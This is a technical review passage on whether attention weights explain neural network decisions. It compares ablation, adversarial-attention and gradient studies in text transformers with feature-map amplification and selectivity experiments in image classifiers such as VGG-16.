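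However, with a tolerance of 0.01, the test can miss sizeable effects of attention on confident predictions. A probability of 0.01 corresponds to a readout score of about −4.6. If new attention pushed the score to −6, the probability would fall to 0.0025 and the prediction would count as unchanged, even though the model now scores the review as much more negative.

One exception was a model that predicted from hospital records whether patients had diabetes. When it predicted that a patient did, disturbing its attention changed the prediction a great deal. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in such records are nearly conclusive, and that the prediction changes sharply if the model does not attend to them.

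### Removing weights until the decision flips

In the same year, Serrano and Smith's *Is Attention Interpretable?* asked the more modest question of whether the weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer, rather than the original words, by their importance to the decision. Their models sorted questions by topic and reviews by star rating, with five or ten classes. In the main design, the final attention layer assigned weights to whole sentences, usually ten or fewer per text.

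They set the highest weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1 and checked whether the model's decision changed. Then they did the same with a randomly chosen weight. These are the percentages of test texts with each outcome:

| Dataset | Only the highest weight flips the decision | Only the random weight does | Both do | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 8.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 89.6 |
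| IMDb | 12.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 84.2 |
| Amazon | 7.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 87.1 |
| Yelp | 8.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 87.7 |

The highest weight clearly matters more than a random one, so attention carries some information about importance. But in more than four out of five texts, removing either one left the decision unchanged. One explanation is redundancy, since a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any of which would be enough to classify it.

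Serrano and Smith therefore removed weights one after another until the decision flipped, and compared several orders of removal. Removing the highest weights first usually took fewer removals than a random order, but often many more than an order based on the gradient, which measures how strongly the decision responds to each weight. In 10 of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the highest-weight-first order on more than half of the test texts.

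The encoder again made a large difference. In models that weighted individual words and had recurrent encoders, Serrano and Smith often had to remove a large share of the text before the decision flipped. It flipped much sooner with encoders that use only two neighbours on each side, and sooner still with no encoder. In the models without an encoder, attention ranked the vectors about as well as the gradient did, or better. Recurrent encoders raised accuracy by 1.5 to 6.4 percentage points over having no encoder, but they also made the attention weights harder to interpret.

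### Uniform attention as a baseline

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied to Jain and Wallace with four experiments. In the simplest, they trained the same classifiers with every attention weight fixed at 1/n for a text of n words. This is the retraining test for a frozen component, with uniform weights as the frozen state. They scored the models by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) and recall (the share of positive cases that the model finds).

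| Task | Average length in words | Learned attention | Uniform attention | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes in hospital records | 1,858 | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.069 |
| Type of anaemia in hospital records | 2,188 | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.039 |
| IMDb film reviews | 179 | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.023 |
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), single sentences | 19 | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.009 |
| 20 Newsgroups, baseball or hockey | 115 | 0.942 | 0.934 | 0.008 |
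| AG News, world or business | 36 | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.004 |

On the last three tasks, learned attention added less than one point of F1, so there is almost no improvement for attention to explain. The 20 Newsgroups test set has only 334 posts, so its difference amounts to about three posts. A heatmap from one of these models may still look sensible, and the trained model may even depend on the attention pattern, but a model that attended to every word equally would have scored almost the same. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore dropped the two news datasets from their further experiments and kept the sentiment sentences as a borderline case.

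Learned attention helped most on the hospital records, which are by far the longest texts. In a record of 1,858 words, uniform attention gives each word a weight of about 0.0005, so the average can easily hide a single informative word. The diabetes task was also the exception in Jain and Wallace's experiments, where altering the attention weights did change the positive predictions. In both sets of experiments, attention mattered for this task because the evidence is in a few places in a long text.

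Learned attention differs from uniform attention in how sharply it is focused and where it is focused, so comparing them without a placebo control cannot separate the effects of these two differences.

### Imported and adversarial attention

Another of Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiments comes closer to isolating location. They built a simpler classifier that processes each word without its neighbours, imposed attention weights taken from the recurrent model, and trained the rest. Combined with the uniform baseline, this gives four versions of the diabetes classifier, with these F1 scores:

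| Encoder | Uniform attention | Attention learned by the recurrent model |
|---|---|---|
| Each word separately | 0.404 | 0.753 |
| Recurrent | 0.706 | 0.775 |

F1 rises by 0.371 from the weakest version to the strongest. Adding only the learned attention produces 94 percent of that rise, and adding only the recurrent encoder produces 81 percent. The two can largely substitute for each other, so a researcher who tested either one alone would credit it with most of the improvement. The comparison favors the learned attention, because a recurrent encoder processed the whole record to compute the attention weights.

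Imported attention also scored higher than uniform attention on the other three tasks, by 0.058 for anaemia, 0.042 for IMDb and 0.012 for the sentiment sentences. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that the weights are not arbitrary, because a different model could use them.

Their main objection to Jain and Wallace was that the altered patterns came from no model. Jain and Wallace had chosen them separately for each text, with the rest of the network held fixed, and an average IMDb review offers 179 weights to adjust for the sake of one output number. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained complete adversarial models, which had to produce their unusual attention by themselves on every text. The training loss was

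$$\mathcal L=\text{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

The first term is the difference between the predictions of the adversarial model a and the original model b, and the second rewards attention that differs from the original model's. A larger λ favours different attention over matching predictions.

Models whose attention diverged from the original by at least 0.4 on average reached F1 scores of 0.775 for diabetes, 0.942 for anaemia, 0.823 for the sentiment sentences and 0.906 for IMDb, all within 0.01 of the originals. Under stronger pressure to diverge, F1 in the diabetes task fell to 0.690 at a divergence of 0.646 and to about 0.64 at the maximum, both below the 0.706 of uniform attention. On IMDb, F1 was still 0.885 at the maximum. The diabetes classifier could therefore keep its whole improvement over uniform attention with a substantially different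 pattern, but lost it when almost all the attention had to go elsewhere.

When Wiegreffe and Pinter imposed adversarial attention on the word-by-word classifier, performance usually fell sharply. On IMDb it scored 0.700, against 0.905 with the original attention. Uniform attention scored 0.863, so most of the drop came from the adversarial weights themselves rather than from losing the original ones. A plausible reason is that the adversarial model's recurrent encoder had moved the evidence to unusual positions, and its attention favored those positions. The word-by-word classifier sees only the word at each position, so it would miss that evidence.

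Attention can vary even without adversarial training. Wiegreffe and Pinter retrained the original classifier from eight random starting points. Attention on the sentiment sentences was similar each time, but attention on records without diabetes varied considerably, so finding a different pattern for such a record shows little. They concluded that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what the explanation is for. Attention can supply a plausible account, but researchers looking for the one true account should be wary of it.

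### Why a weight is not a contribution

All these experiments treat the weight as the quantity of interest. But an attention layer adds up weighted vectors, and a weight says nothing about the size of the vector it multiplies. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, wrote the output of a transformer's attention head for token i as

$$y_i=\sum_j \alpha_{i,j}\,f(x_j),\qquad f(x)=(xW^V+b^V)\,W^O$$

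where $f(x_j)$ is the vector of token j after the value and output matrices have transformed it. They proposed to measure the contribution of token j by the length, or norm, of the product, $\lVert\alpha_{i,j}f(x_j)\rVert$. Suppose a head gives one token a weight of 0.7 and another 0.3, and that the norms of their transformed vectors are 0.1 and 2. The first token contributes 0.07 and the second 0.6, so the token with less than half the attention contributes more than eight times as much.

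Kobayashi and colleagues analysed BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words, on 992 Wikipedia passages. Earlier studies had found that BERT attends heavily to the separator token, a marker between passages with no content of its own, and that changing these weights hardly affects its predictions. The length of the separator's transformed vector explains why. The larger the weight on a separator, the shorter this vector tended to be (rank correlation −0.69), so the separator's contribution was small. For ordinary words, the correlation was close to zero (−0.06). Attention heads may attend to the separator when the other tokens hold nothing useful.

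BERT also reduces the influence of common words through vector norms rather than attention weights. Rarer words had longer transformed vectors (rank correlation 0.75), but a word's attention weight was almost unrelated to its frequency (0.06). If training had improved a model by making it discount common words in this way, comparing attention weights before and after training would have shown almost no sign of the change.

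The norm is also limited because it ignores direction. A long vector may not change the margin, and two long vectors that point in opposite directions can cancel out.

### The part of attention that reaches the output

Different attention weights can produce exactly the same output from a head. For example, if three tokens have one-component value vectors of 1, 0 and −1, weights of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.30 give an output of 0.20, and so do weights of 0.55, 0.10 and 0.35. Such alternatives exist whenever there are at least two more tokens than components in a value vector, which is common in long texts.

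*Order in the Court* (2021) describes several repairs that the 2019 dispute inspired, including sparser attention and a method by Brunner and colleagues that removes the part of an attention pattern that doesn't affect the output. *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (Sun and Marasović, 2021) applied this method to BERT and found that the remaining attention was less associated with the separator token, which fits the small contributions Kobayashi and colleagues had measured for that token. *Order in the Court* notes that Bastings and Filippova questioned why anyone should try to rescue attention as an explanation when other measures of importance already exist.

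Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, defended it with a variant called efficient attention, which removes only the parts of a pattern that affect neither the output nor the sum of the weights. Both patterns in the example above then become about 0.43, 0.33 and 0.23. They report that replacing the original attention with its efficient part left predictions unchanged, adversarial patterns with the same predictions shared the same efficient part, and swapping in a different efficient part changed the predictions. They conclude that this part of attention is causally relevant.

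The conclusion is correct but weaker than it sounds. With fixed values, two attention patterns have the same efficient part exactly when they give the head the same output. Swapping the efficient part is therefore the same intervention as changing the head's output, and few people doubted that this output matters. Efficient weights can also be negative, although Naim and Asher claim that they never are and can therefore be read as shares. With the same three values, weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 become about 0.82, 0.33 and −0.15. Naim and Asher do accept that many different patterns may suffice in text classification, because a favourable review can contain several passages that are each enough to classify it.

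### Predicting the effects of ablation

A large language model has hundreds of heads or more, and a common shortcut is to average their weights. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, found that such averages can be quite inaccurate guides to which parts of a prompt influenced the answer. Their alternative, AT2, gives each head its own coefficient. The score of a source s, such as a sentence in the prompt, is

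$$\tau_s=\sum_{\ell,h}\theta_{\ell h}\,A_{\ell h}(s)$$

where $A_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention that head h in layer ℓ pays to the source, averaged over the tokens of the answer. To learn the coefficients θ, they deleted random sets of sources from training examples and measured how the probability of the model's answer changed. Once trained, AT2 needs no further deletions. It predicted their effects about as well as methods that repeat the deletions for every new example, at a fraction of the cost.

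So attention weights do contain information about influence, but ablation is needed first to identify which heads to trust. In one example, a model had to find the shortest field goal in a report on an American football game. One head attended to the three relevant distances, while two others attended to seemingly unrelated parts of the text. Averaging all three heads would have made the first head's focus on the distances harder to see.

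The same problem limits a finding in *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), which examines why language models sometimes use a word after an instruction not to. In the cases where most failures occurred, the forbidden word in the instruction received an average attention weight of 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded. The words "Do not" received 0.006 either way. Average attention at that point therefore does not explain the difference between success and failure. But these figures are averaged over heads, so a few decisive heads could differ without changing them much.

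Intervening on attention directly can also give poor results. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) ranked the steps in a model's written reasoning by their influence on later steps. They measured influence either by deleting a step from the text or by setting the attention weights on it to zero in a single transformer layer. They then scored each ranking by how far the probability of the later text fell when they removed the top-ranked steps. For one model with 8 billion parameters, tested on school mathematics problems, the deletion ranking scored 231 and the attention ranking scored 107, even though they had picked the best layer for the attention method. A step can still influence the model through all the other layers, so part of the gap reflects how narrow the intervention was.

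### Explaining the attention itself

Even when attention causes a model's output, it may not explain much. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, give the example of a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops at "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, continues with "Sally" because it attends to the earlier "Sally", but this does not explain why it attends there.

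Their method starts from the matching score between a query and a key, before the softmax. If the vectors at the two positions are sums of features, $\sum_i a_i u_i$ and $\sum_j b_j w_j$, the score splits into one term for each pair of features:

$$\text{score}=\sum_{i,j} a_i b_j\,u_i^{T}W_{QK}w_j$$

Here u and w are the feature directions, a and b are their strengths, and $W_{QK}$ combines the query and key matrices. In practice there are also bias and error terms. For "Aunt Sally", a feature for names of aunts and uncles made an important contribution. When Kamath and colleagues removed this feature from the keys of the relevant heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

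In another test, Haiku answered "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and others do so when they clash. Kamath and colleagues strengthened a feature for red and weakened one for yellow, but only in the queries of these heads. Attention moved from the first group to the second, and the answer changed to "No". Because the intervention changed the matching scores and not the values, it is much better evidence than a heatmap that attention plays a causal role. However, the evidence comes from a few hand-picked prompts, and the method explains the scores better than the final weights, which also depend on the other tokens' scores.

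### A transformer that classifies elliptic curves

An experiment in number theory shows how far attention weights can differ from causal effects. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b, and its rank is roughly the number of independent infinite families of rational solutions. Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, trained small two-layer transformers to tell curves of rank 0 from curves of rank 1. The input was a sequence of 128 numbers called Frobenius traces. For most primes p, the trace at position p is the difference between p + 1 and the number of solutions modulo p. The traces at prime positions determine all the others.

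The models classified about 99 percent of the curves correctly, and their attention weights seemed to show how. In 198 of the 200 first-layer heads across 50 trained models, prime positions received more attention than composite ones. Konda then patched activations in a representative model, one position at a time, using 200 pairs of curves of different rank. The patch effect is the average share of the output difference that a patch restored. The attention weights come from one head in the first layer.

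| Position | Patch effect | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 0.034 | below 0.01 |
| 13 | 0.031 | 0.095 |
| 19 | 0.022 | 0.029 |
| 7 | 0.018 | 0.069 |
| 47 | 0.018 | below 0.01 |
| 11 | below 0.01 | 0.101 |

Position 31 had the largest effect but received almost no attention, and position 11 had hardly any effect despite receiving the most. Three composite positions, 9, 25 and 26, were also among the ten with the largest effects. The attention weights thus correctly indicated that primes matter but were misleading about which ones.

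The patching results also need caution. Every effect is small, and the table shows only one of the layer's four heads, so another head may have read position 31. The Mestre-Nagao heuristic is a formula from number theory that estimates the rank from a weighted sum of the traces at primes. It gives position 11 more weight than position 31, so it doesn't predict the patching order either. Yet Konda found that the input weights of the most informative neuron in the second layer's MLP had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the weights in this formula.

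The direct contributions of all the attention heads to the output together accounted for less than 15 percent of the variance, and those of the second layer's MLP accounted for the largest share. That figure leaves out the heads' indirect effect. The model classifies each curve from the vector of an extra token that starts out identical for every curve, so the MLP gets all its information about a particular curve through attention.

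## Amplifying feature maps by category preference in an image classifier

In Konda's transformer, the positions that received the most attention often did not have the largest effects. Similarly, what a feature map in a convolutional network responds to can differ from what it contributes to the output. A map that responds strongly to photographs of bathtubs looks like a bathtub detector, and Lindsay and Miller tested whether amplifying such maps helps the network find more bathtubs.

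The idea comes from neuroscience, where recordings show that neurons change their firing rates when an animal pays attention. In Treue and Martinez-Trujillo's feature similarity gain model, attending to a feature multiplies each neuron's activity by a factor that depends on how much the neuron prefers that feature. Neurons that prefer it respond more strongly, and neurons that prefer something else respond more weakly. Many other changes accompany this one in an animal, but a researcher can make this change alone in an artificial network.

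### Imposing attention on a trained network

Lindsay and Miller used VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers that had learned to sort photographs into a thousand categories. They replaced its readout with 20 yes-or-no classifiers, one each for categories such as bathtub, toaster and artichoke. To measure what each feature map prefers, they showed the network 35 photographs per category and averaged the map's activity over all locations. The tuning value of map k in layer l for category c is

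$$f_c^{lk}=\frac{\bar r_c^{\,lk}-\bar r^{\,lk}}{\sigma^{lk}}$$

where the numerator is the map's average activity for that category minus its average for all 700 photographs, and σ is the standard deviation over the 700. A map that averages 10 overall with a standard deviation of 5, and 12 for bathtubs, has a tuning value of 0.4 for bathtubs.

Attention to category c then changes the activity x of every unit in the map to

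$$x=(1+\beta f_c^{lk})\,[I]_+$$

Here I is the input from the layer below, the brackets set negative inputs to zero, and β is the strength of attention. The tuning values had an average magnitude of 0.38, and in later layers performance peaked at a β of about 0.75. At that strength, attention raises the activity of a map with a tuning value of 0.38 by 28.5 percent (0.75 × 0.38) and lowers the activity of a map with a value of −0.38 by the same percentage. Each map's percentage change depends on the category the network is looking for and is the same for every image.

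The classifiers had learned from ordinary photographs, but the test images were harder. Merged images overlaid two photographs from different categories, and array images placed four photographs on a grid. Half of the test images contained the category in question, so guessing would give 50 percent. These are the average accuracies without attention and with attention at the last convolutional layer:

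| Test images | No attention | Attention | Improvement in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged | 64.4% | 83.2% | 18.8 |
| Array | 55.6% | 78.4% | 22.8 |

No parameter changed between the two conditions, so the multiplication caused the whole improvement. Two controls help show which property of the multiplication mattered. Lindsay and Miller had picked the best strength for each category, and the study's reviewers worried that tuning the strength might improve performance by itself. Lindsay and Miller therefore added a control that scaled all feature maps by the same factor, again choosing the best factor for each category, but this did not reproduce the improvement. In the second control, they reversed the sign of every tuning value, which kept the magnitudes of the changes but suppressed the maps that prefer the category, and overall performance fell.

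The improvement therefore depends on which maps receive which factor. However, neither control is an ideal placebo, because uniform scaling gives every map the same factor and reversed tuning harms performance. Shuffling the tuning values among the maps would have kept the range of factors and removed only their connection with preference.

### Tuning values and gradient values

The benefit grew with depth, and attention in the early layers helped little. To find out why, Lindsay and Miller compared tuning values with gradient values, which measure how a change in a map's activity would affect the output:

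$$g_c^{lk}=-\frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{n=1}^{N_c}\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial E(n)}{\partial x_{ij}^{lk}(n)}$$

E(n) is the network's error on image n, $N_c$ is the number of images that contain the category, and H and W are the map's height and width. A positive value means that more activity in the map would make the network more likely to choose category c, and a negative value means it would make the network less likely to do so.

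A map's tuning value depends on the layers before it and its gradient value on the layers after it, so the two can disagree. Their average correlation was about 0.2 in the early layers and rose to about 0.5 in the late ones. This was higher than for shuffled data, but even at 0.5, one value accounts for only a quarter of the variance in the other. In the last four convolutional layers, some maps with tuning values above 1 had gradient values near zero or below it. For example, a map that responds to smooth white surfaces would prefer bathtubs to most other categories, but later layers might use it mainly as evidence for washbasins. Amplifying it during a search for bathtubs would then push the network towards the wrong answer.

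Lindsay and Miller next set the amplification by gradient values instead of tuning values. They recalculated the gradients for the yes-or-no classifiers, using images not used for testing. In layers 5 to 8, this improved accuracy on merged images significantly more than tuning did, and on array images the advantage extended to layer 9. At the final layers, the two methods reached the same peak. Amplifying maps in the middle layers could therefore have improved accuracy more, but preference was a poor guide to which of those maps to amplify.

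How much amplifying a map helps also depends on the task. Lindsay and Miller made images with two striped patches that differed in orientation and colour. In one task, the network had to detect whether a given orientation was present. In the other, it had to name the colour of the patch with that orientation. A map's orientation preferences are the same in both tasks, but its gradient values for one task did not correlate positively with those for the other.

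The best layer for tuning-based attention also differed between tasks. In *Understanding Biological Visual Attention Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, the 2017 preprint of the study, Lindsay and Miller found that orientation detection improved most at layer 10 (14.4 points) and colour naming at layer 2 (7.8 points). Orientation tuning was strongest in the middle layers, so in both tasks, amplifying orientation preferences helped most outside the layers where they were clearest.

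### What happens to the change in later layers

To track the effect of attention through the network, Lindsay and Miller divided each feature map's activity with attention by its activity without it. They ordered these ratios from the map's most preferred orientation to its least preferred and fitted a line. The feature similarity gain model predicts a ratio above 1 for preferred orientations and below 1 for the others, so the line should slope downwards. It did in the layer where they applied attention according to tuning, as the intervention guaranteed, but the pattern weakened through the later layers.

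In a related test with ordinary photographs, Lindsay and Miller applied attention to a category at layer 2 and recorded activity at layer 12. Attention raised activity in some maps and lowered it in others about equally, whether or not the maps preferred the category. More generally, amplifying an early layer often made later maps that preferred the attended category less active. This may be why applying attention to all 13 layers at once worked no better than applying it to the best single layer. The reviewers objected that the all-layer test used only a tenth of the usual range of strengths, so a different combination might have done better.

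By contrast, the effects of gradient-based attention bore little resemblance to the feature similarity gain model at the layer where it was applied, but clearly showed the model's pattern in the final layer. A researcher who recorded only the final layer would see maps that prefer the target become more active and might conclude that attention had amplified them directly, when it had actually been applied several layers earlier and followed a different rule.

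Lindsay and Miller also asked which description of an activity change best predicts its effect on performance. They compared two measures, both calculated for images that contained the target orientation:

- The slope measure plots each map's activity ratio against its tuning value for that orientation and takes the slope of the fitted line. A steep upward slope means that attention amplified maps according to preference.
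- The vector-angle measure starts with the average activity pattern for all images that the classifier labelled as containing the orientation, rightly or wrongly. It then calculates whether attention turned the network's response towards this positive-classification direction, using the cosine of the angle between them.

Lindsay and Miller correlated each measure with the change in performance across different orientations, attention strengths and layers of application. The vector angle had a significantly higher correlation in layers 1 to 5. In their reply to the reviewers, they called these results "modest rather than striking" and moved them to the supplement.

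Performance here meant only the true positive rate. As attention grows stronger, true and false positives both increase, so overall accuracy rises and then falls. Using only true positives is reasonable because a correlation coefficient measures linear relationships and would miss this curve, but it limits what the vector angle can explain. The positive-classification direction is an average over every image the classifier accepted, including false positives. Turning the activations towards it should make a positive classification more likely for any image, so the angle could track the true positive rate well without showing how well the network separates targets from other images.

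### The cost in false alarms

The preprint gives the error rates behind the 18.8-point improvement on merged images. Applying the formulas for sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c) to these averages gives the last two columns:

| Condition | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attention | 30.3% | 1.4% | 64.4% | 1.68 | 1.36 |
| Best attention strength | 80.1% | 13.7% | 83.2% | 1.94 | 0.12 |

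Without attention, the classifiers gave far too many negative answers, probably because they were trained on clear photographs, whereas merging halves the pixel values of each picture. Attention made them much more likely to give positive answers and also improved their sensitivity somewhat. If the evidence were normally distributed with equal spread, lowering the threshold alone would have raised accuracy to about 80 percent, accounting for more than 15 points of the 18.8-point gain.

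That estimate is rough because it treats averages over 20 quite different categories as if they came from one detector. Lindsay and Miller directly compared attention with shifting the classifiers' thresholds alone. Attention at the last convolutional layer gave a better trade-off between hits and false alarms, so a threshold shift cannot explain the whole improvement. But much of the improvement may have come from correcting the classifiers' bias toward answering no. When the task was to detect an orientation in a particular quarter of the image, feature-based attention lowered the criterion more, and spatial attention raised sensitivity more.

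The size of the activity change also matters, since a network might need an unrealistically large one to improve. Lindsay and Miller estimated how much the model's activity had to change to reproduce the effects of attention in experiments on people and monkeys. For four experiments on people, about 5 percent was enough, which is similar to the 7 percent change recorded by other researchers in monkeys' motion-sensitive neurons. To match a study that measured both behaviour and neurons in monkeys, however, the model needed a change of about 12 percent, while the recorded neurons in visual area V4 had changed by only 3.6 percent. Lindsay and Miller suggest that changes in the correlations between neurons, or in other brain areas, may have contributed. They describe the comparison as a check on orders of magnitude, and a network without noise or feedback connections can't support a much more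 precise one.

### Learning which maps to amplify

A researcher can also learn the factors through training instead of calculating them from preferences. In *The Costs and Benefits of Goal-Directed Attention in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Roads and Love (2020) inserted 512 attention weights into VGG-16, one for each feature map at the end of its fourth block of convolutional layers. The weights could not be negative, and all other parameters stayed fixed. They trained the weights for each of 200 target categories at five intensities. The intensity α is the share of the training loss that comes from the target category, and the rest comes from the other 999 categories. At α = 0.001 every category counts equally, so this setting is a control with the same extra parameters and the same kind of training but no target.

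Hits and false alarms both rose with intensity, and the criterion fell throughout. Sensitivity rose and then declined, peaking at α = 0.5 on ordinary photographs and on blended images like those of Lindsay and Miller. On natural adversarial images, which are unaltered photographs selected because image networks misclassify them, sensitivity peaked at 0.999 and fell at 1, where focus on the target is complete. Luo and colleagues tested no values between 0.002 and 0.5 or between 0.5 and 0.999, so the exact peaks are unknown.

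Learned amplification raised sensitivity relative to the control, so it did more than make the network more likely to name the target. It also outperformed a common alternative, retraining the final layer for each target, in all three experiments. This advantage was not due to having more parameters, since the final layer has 4,096,000 weights and there were only 512 attention weights. Luo and colleagues suggest that the final layer may come too late in the network to change how it represents the image.

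One demonstration shows why false alarms need to be counted. The network's top label for a well-known ambiguous photograph of a dalmatian was "shower curtain", with a probability of 5 percent. With attention weights trained for dalmatians, its top label was "dalmatian", with a probability of 55 percent. The change is impressive, but a network that labelled every image a dalmatian would also have been correct on this one.

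In *Understanding top-down attention using task-oriented ablation design*, Bickford Smith, Luo and colleagues (2021) asked when such amplification helps most. They trained attention weights at VGG-16's last convolutional layer for 2,000 tasks, each consisting of two categories, and compared them with weights trained on all 1,000 categories. Accuracy rose on every task. A linear regression on six properties of the tasks explained 88 percent of the variance in the size of the improvement.

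The best predictor of improvement was difficulty, measured as the baseline model's error rate on the two categories. An extra 10 points of error was associated with about 6.8 more points of improvement. Visual clutter, which psychologists often connect with attention, had only a small effect, and object size had no significant effect. The attention weights also moved further from their general-purpose values on difficult tasks. Bickford Smith and colleagues explain that training on a thousand categories requires a compromise, which suppresses some features that would help with a particular pair, and that attention restores them.

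The explanation is plausible, but the regression supports it less than it seems to. If baseline error is 5 percent, accuracy cannot rise by more than 5 points, so difficulty limits the possible improvement whatever the mechanism. The accuracy test also used only images from the two chosen categories, although the network could answer with any of the thousand. A bias toward naming the chosen two would therefore have raised measured accuracy, and the test would have missed any false alarms on other images. Training on equal numbers of images from inside and outside the pair should have limited this bias, but the accuracy figures do not show by how much.

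A more recent model learns the amplification separately for each image. *Modeling attention and binding in the brain through bidirectional recurrent gating* (Salehi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that processes an image several times. After each pass, a second pathway produces attention maps, which multiply the feature maps in the next pass. On photographs of celebrities, where blonde hair is strongly associated with being labelled female, the first pass relied on hair to classify sex. Later passes emphasised facial features and were more accurate.

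The units in this network came to resemble neurons whose response gain changes with attention. The multiplication was built into the design, so the network learned only where to apply it. Later passes also give the network more computation, so comparing passes gives weaker evidence for amplification than an experiment that changes only the multiplication factors.

### Removing class-selective units

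Ablation provides another test of whether preference indicates usefulness. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how strongly each unit favours a single class with the index

$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_{max}-\mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max}+\mu_{-max}}$$

where $\mu_{max}$ is the unit's average activity for its favourite class and $\mu_{-max}$ its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 6 for its favourite class and 2 for the rest has an index of 0.5. A unit that responds to only one class has an index of 1.

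They set one unit or feature map at a time to zero and measured how much the network's loss on test images increased. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and the increase in loss was only 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing the more selective maps tended to increase the loss less. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, removing selective maps did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

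Morcos and colleagues also found that batch normalisation, a common rescaling step in training, made feature maps less selective but increased the information they carried about the classes. For example, a map that responds strongly to half the classes and weakly to the other half narrows the choice considerably, but its selectivity index is low because no single class stands out.

These measures of overall performance can hide damage to a single class, as *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* found. Measuring each class separately brings ablation closer to Lindsay and Miller's search tasks, which also ask about one category at a time. But *Selectivity considered harmful* points out that the damaged class was not always the one the unit preferred, and that accuracy for other classes sometimes rose enough to compensate. Redundancy also complicates ablation. *Towards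 falsifiable interpretability research* cites a 2018 study whose single-unit results agreed with those of Morcos and colleagues, but which found selectivity mildly beneficial when it removed many units together.

Leavitt and Morcos avoided these problems with the selectivity term that they added to the training loss, $-\alpha\mu_{SI}$, where $\mu_{SI}$ is the average selectivity index across the network. A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. *Selectivity considered harmful* reports these results, with 20 training runs for each setting:

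| Network and data | Change in selectivity | Effect on test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | Reduced | Rose by over 2% at best |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Reduced about 2.5-fold | None |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Reduced about 20-fold | Fell by about 2% |
| All networks tested | Increased | Fell significantly |

The penalty might only move a network's selectivity from single units to combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combinations and concluded that the penalty had reduced their selectivity too.

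These results are compatible with the improvement that Lindsay and Miller obtained. Lindsay and Miller amplified the preferences a network had already learned, for one search at a time, whereas Leavitt and Morcos changed selectivity for all classes at once and let the rest of the network adapt. Amplifying the maps that prefer toasters can help a trained network find toasters even if another network could have learned to recognise them without such maps.

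Later work suggests that the importance of selective units varies with depth and with the stage of training. *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution* (2019) found that selectivity was strongly related to a unit's importance in shallow layers but less so in deeper ones. On ImageNet it found no regular relation across the layers. These results are not directly comparable with Lindsay and Miller's, in which preference became a better guide in later layers. Lindsay and Miller's gradient values measure whether more activity favours a particular category, whereas importance here means a unit's contribution to the network's overall performance.

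*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that selective units matter for learning during the first epochs, or passes through the training data. Ablating units in a finished network can therefore miss what selective units contributed earlier. Leavitt and Morcos had mostly not examined how the importance of selectivity changes over training. Their networks could still reach high accuracy with little selectivity, so networks may usually rely on selective units early in training without needing to.

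## Response gain against receptive-field changes in spatial attention

Lindsay and Miller knew that multiplying feature maps had improved performance, because they changed nothing else. But one multiplication can change several things inside a network, and only some of those changes may affect performance. In *Gain, not concomitant changes in spatial receptive field properties, improves task performance*, Fox, Birman and colleagues (2023) separated these changes for attention to a location.

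A unit's receptive field is the part of the image that affects its activity. When people or monkeys attend to a place, neurons that respond to that place become more active, and their receptive fields tend to shift towards it and shrink. Several research groups have proposed that these receptive-field changes improve perception, for example by reducing uncertainty about an object's position. Others suspected that these changes are side effects of response gain.

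Suppose, for example, that a unit adds up the brightness at positions 1, 2 and 3 with equal weight, and that attention multiplies the brightness at those positions by 1, 2 and 4 respectively. The unit then responds more strongly, the centre of its receptive field moves from 2 to 2.43, and the field's spread (its standard deviation) falls from 0.82 to 0.73.

### The search task and the network

Seven people, including one of the study's authors, searched grids of four photographs for a target category such as bananas or Ferris wheels. On half the trials, a line pointed to the only quadrant that could contain the target, and on the rest, lines pointed to all four. Half the grids contained the target, and each grid appeared for between 8 and 267 milliseconds. Pointing to one quadrant raised sensitivity (d′) by a factor of 1.67. Observers needed 38 milliseconds to reach a d′ of 1 when one quadrant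 was cued and 155 milliseconds when all four were.

The network, CORnet-Z, has four convolutional layers designed to resemble stages of the primate visual system. Its last layer produces 512 feature maps, each with 7 by 7 locations. Fox and colleagues averaged each map over its 49 locations and trained a yes-or-no classifier for each of 20 categories on the 512 averages. The classifiers learned from single full-size photographs, so the image grids were harder for them.

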